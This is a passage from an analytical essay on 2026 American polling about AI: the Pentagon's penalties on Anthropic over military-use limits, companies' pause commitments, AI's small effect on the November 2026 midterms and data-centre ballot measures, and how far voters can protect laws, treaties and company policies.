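| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (people aware of the dispute only) | 50% | 57% | 39% |

Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to say that a human should always make the final decision, but they disagreed about what the government could do to a company that insisted on it. Among Republicans, 81% wanted a human always to make the final decision and 54% supported using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, so at least 35% must have held both views (81 + 54 − 100). They may have trusted the armed forces, rather than companies, to keep a human in charge. Some may have sided with a Republican administration.

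So the number of people who agree with a principle doesn't reliably predict how many will defend it in a real dispute. Politicians who override a popular limit seldom argue against the principle. They can argue instead about who should decide, a question on which the public was much more divided. When ITIF asked respondents whom they trusted most on decisions about AI, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% the military and 14% AI companies, while 25% weren't sure.

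ITIF's question about choosing between the company and the military also didn't mention a rival. "National security" may have made some people think of China, but no respondent read that China's army had no such restrictions. In the sample, 53% were very concerned about other nations using AI for military purposes against the US, and 71% agreed that the US should research and develop AI-controlled weapons to understand them and defend against enemies, even if it chose not to deploy them. Since 67% thought that companies should limit how people use their products, at least 38% must have held both that view and the view that the US should do the weapons research (71 + 67 − 100). A question that mentioned a Chinese programme might have moved some of them to the military's side.

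Rocco reports a second poll, which Americans for Responsible Innovation took on 6–8 March, after the Pentagon's ban. Of 2,200 adults, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement, and 76% were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented surveillance of Americans. The group had a stake in the dispute because its president had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation. The poll's result on lethal force is close to ITIF's 79%, though the wording differed. Neither group asked the same questions before and after the ban, so the polls can't show whether the Pentagon's case changed anyone's mind.

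The Pentagon acted against the majority view, and it had little reason to expect punishment. In ITIF's poll, only 12% had heard a lot about the dispute, while 56% had heard not much or nothing at all. When asked about supply-chain risk designations, 30% were unsure what they thought. More publicity might not have helped Anthropic. Among all adults, 47% considered the penalties overreach and 29% thought them necessary for national security. Among those who knew of the dispute, the figures were 50% and 35%, so fewer people were undecided, but the margin in Anthropic's favor was 15 points instead of 18.

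Anthropic kept its limits under pressure, but they covered only its own products. The Pentagon can turn to a supplier with fewer objections, in which case Anthropic's refusal wouldn't stop the army from using autonomous weapons. The 79% of Americans who want a human to make every decision to kill are asking for a rule about what the army does, which no single company can provide.

### A pause that depended on one company

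In the same month, Anthropic dropped a different commitment, its unilateral promises to pause, as The Next Web noted later in the year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a reciprocal global freeze. The usual argument for requiring reciprocity is that a company that stops alone loses its place at the frontier while the technology advances anyway.

Public opinion can't easily explain why Anthropic kept its limits on military use and dropped its promise to pause. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% supported a conditional halt to smarter-than-human AI, while 53% supported letting companies restrict military uses. If public support had determined the outcome, the promise to pause should have been more likely to survive.

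A more likely explanation is that a pause would hurt a company more than refusing one customer, even a very large one. After refusing a customer, the company can still train its next model and sell it to everyone else. If it paused, it could lose the lead on which its income and influence depend, and its competitors would gain most. The opponent may matter too, since defying the government can attract sympathy and perhaps employees, whereas falling behind competitors only loses business.

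According to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that they pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Such an agreement would partly solve the problem with Anthropic's old promise, because labs that kept to it would not lose ground to other participants. But it would restrain nobody until enough labs joined, and any lab that suspected another of cheating would have a reason to leave. Anthropic's promise applied from the start, but the company could end it alone, and voters have no formal role in either arrangement.

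Company leaders' political spending shows how these preferences differ from views on regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and one of the two executives behind the proposal, is among the largest donors to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The two positions are compatible for someone who would rather have companies agree on limits than have lawmakers impose them. Anthropic, which dropped its own promise to pause, is a major backer of Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. This is also consistent, because a law would bind Anthropic's American competitors too.

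### Did AI decide votes in November 2026?

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave voters their first real chance to reward or punish politicians over AI. Five weeks earlier, a Quinnipiac University poll had found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats then won both the House and the Senate. The poll and the result together don't establish that support for guardrails helped Democrats win.

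The available evidence suggests that few people based their vote on AI. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote, and AI came last at 1%, according to the firm's founder, whose panel remarks are described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. In June, Fortune had reported that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, although its importance to voters had grown the most.

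A popular position adds little to a candidate's margin when few people vote on it. As a rough calculation, suppose a share *s* of voters choose between two candidates based only on AI, and a share *q* of those voters prefer the candidate who wants stricter guardrails. That candidate's margin is *s* × (2*q* − 1) larger than if those voters had split evenly. Using Cygnal's 1% for *s* and Quinnipiac's 71% for *q*, the gain is 0.01 × 0.42, or about 0.4 percentage points.

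Few contests are that close. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Republican Senator Darline Graham by 51.1% to 46.7% after attacking her as "Data Center Darline" (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). If people who voted on AI split 71–29, they would have had to cast about one vote in ten to account for the whole margin. This calculation is crude, because people who vote on AI may be more one-sided than everyone else, and an issue can influence people who don't name it as their main reason. For example, someone who voted on the cost of living may have been thinking of an electricity bill they blamed on a data centre.

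#### Data centres and the cost of living

AI did feature in the campaign, mostly through data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

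Resistance to data centres was widespread beyond those places. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own community. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all took a hard line on data centres in their platforms.

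These results show that people will vote against part of the AI industry when the question is local and the harms are visible. Their concerns included electricity bills, water and environmental damage. In focus groups, some participants called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor on the same panel, thought broader anxiety about AI also affected how people saw the buildings.

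A resident can vote against a local data centre and still want the US to build it elsewhere and beat China in AI. If enough communities refuse, the US could end up with less computing power, which is its main advantage over China. This would be a kind of unilateral restraint that voters hadn't chosen, and it wouldn't add any safety testing.

The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding those companies to account. The group's report, *The AI Election* (2026), found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The most common message linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, though some candidates warned of AI's dangers.

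The group argues that campaigns test messages carefully before paying for them, so the more than 130 campaigns that used this one must have had good evidence that it worked. That is a reasonable argument about a message that attacks rich companies over prices, but it is weaker evidence that voters wanted limits on frontier AI, which most of these advertisements apparently didn't mention.

#### Counting winners and losers

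Other attempts to measure AI's influence looked at which politicians lost. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from "AI Skeptic" to "AI Booster", and its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. The article doesn't compare this with the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters by chance. The article's Senate figure is also unreliable, because it names two boosters among five defeated Republicans but gives the share as 60% instead of 40%.

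In Ohio, CBS News (2026) found that voters who opposed data centres in their community backed the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who had attacked the Republican senator over tax breaks for the centres. This is weak evidence that the issue helped Brown, because opponents of data centres were probably a large majority of Ohio's voters, as they were elsewhere, and most large groups of voters lean towards the winner.

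Campaign money is no better a guide. Political funds linked to the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost, whichever side of the industry had funded them. In Florida, Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 on a challenger who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. If voters had been choosing between strict and light regulation, Republicans with pro-safety money should have done clearly better than other Republicans. The national swing against their party seems to have mattered much more.

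The two networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their television and online advertisements were also largely about subjects other than AI (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). Voters can't react to a position on AI that the advertisements don't mention.

#### Little to choose between

Even voters who cared about AI safety often had no obvious way to vote for it. Newsweek found that the average views of Republican and Democratic lawmakers were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. The parties differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on a five-point scale and Democrats 1.97. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 42% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 29% the Republicans, while 16% had no opinion, compared with at most 6% on each of the six other issues in the poll.

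Some races had the same problem. In Michigan's Senate race, the Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted a ban on superintelligence, and the Republican, Mike Rogers, also wanted to slow AI, so a voter who wanted AI slowed could have supported either. In June, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for the House after Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First had spent about $15 million on Bores's side, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, though the industry could still present Bores's loss as a warning to other politicians.

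Elections can still influence politicians who only expect AI to matter to voters. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser on the panel that Mills describes, said that the governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public resistance but had not seen their private polls. Republicans in Congress also proposed a bill to stop households paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need, but it failed to pass. In each case politicians reacted to complaints about the cost of AI infrastructure, and they had less reason to worry about losing votes if a developer skipped a safety test on a frontier model.

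AI decides few votes now, but that could change quickly after an accident. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians who remember the polls may avoid weakening safety rules in case an accident follows.

### Which commitments can voters reach?

How much public support can protect a commitment depends partly on who has the power to end it.

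| Commitment | Who can end it | How voters can respond | A relevant case |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding it | Vote for state and federal lawmakers, and in some states on the law itself | Congress rejected a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025 |
| Federal law | Congress and the president, or two thirds of both chambers without the president | Vote for Congress and the president | The US has no comprehensive AI law |
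| Treaty | In practice, the president alone, or the other country | Vote for a president every four years | The US left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty although two thirds of Americans opposed it |
| Company policy | The company's leaders | Stop buying its products, or ask lawmakers to make the policy a law | Google dropped its pledge on AI weapons, and Anthropic its promise to pause |

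Laws give voters the most influence and need the least continuing attention from them. Repealing a law requires assembling a majority, which gives its supporters time to notice and object. This protects bad laws as much as good ones. Courts can still strike down a popular law, and a law can fail if the government stops enforcing it.

The same obstacles make new laws hard to pass. Democrats will control Congress for Trump's last two years, but they would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to pass a law without the president's signature. Existing state laws may be fairly safe from a federal override during that time, because a Democratic Congress would have to agree to it. New federal safety rules are less likely, even with most voters in favour.

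Treaties are harder for voters to protect. Senate approval requires a two-thirds vote, so a minority of senators can block a popular treaty, and presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. The UN talks on autonomous weapons could at best produce an agreement that a future president could abandon the same way. The rival can also end a treaty, and American voters have no say in that.

Voters have the least influence over company policies, which contain many of the current commitments on frontier AI. Customers could punish a company for weakening its safety policy, but most probably wouldn't hear of the change, and the alternatives may come from companies that never made such a promise. Governments and large business customers have more influence because they can write conditions into contracts. A government can also use that influence against a safety limit, as the Pentagon did.

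A popular company promise could last longer if it became law. On the panel after the midterms, Nick Penniman, the founder of the political reform group Issue One, called for a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before release, and Persily suggested pre-release tests and incident reports. Congress could also write the limits in the Pentagon dispute into law by requiring a human decision before any weapon kills. Because such a law would apply to every supplier, the military could not avoid it by changing contractors. In ITIF's poll, 81% of both parties' supporters agreed with the principle, so the harder task would be keeping their support once opponents argued that China's army had no such rule.
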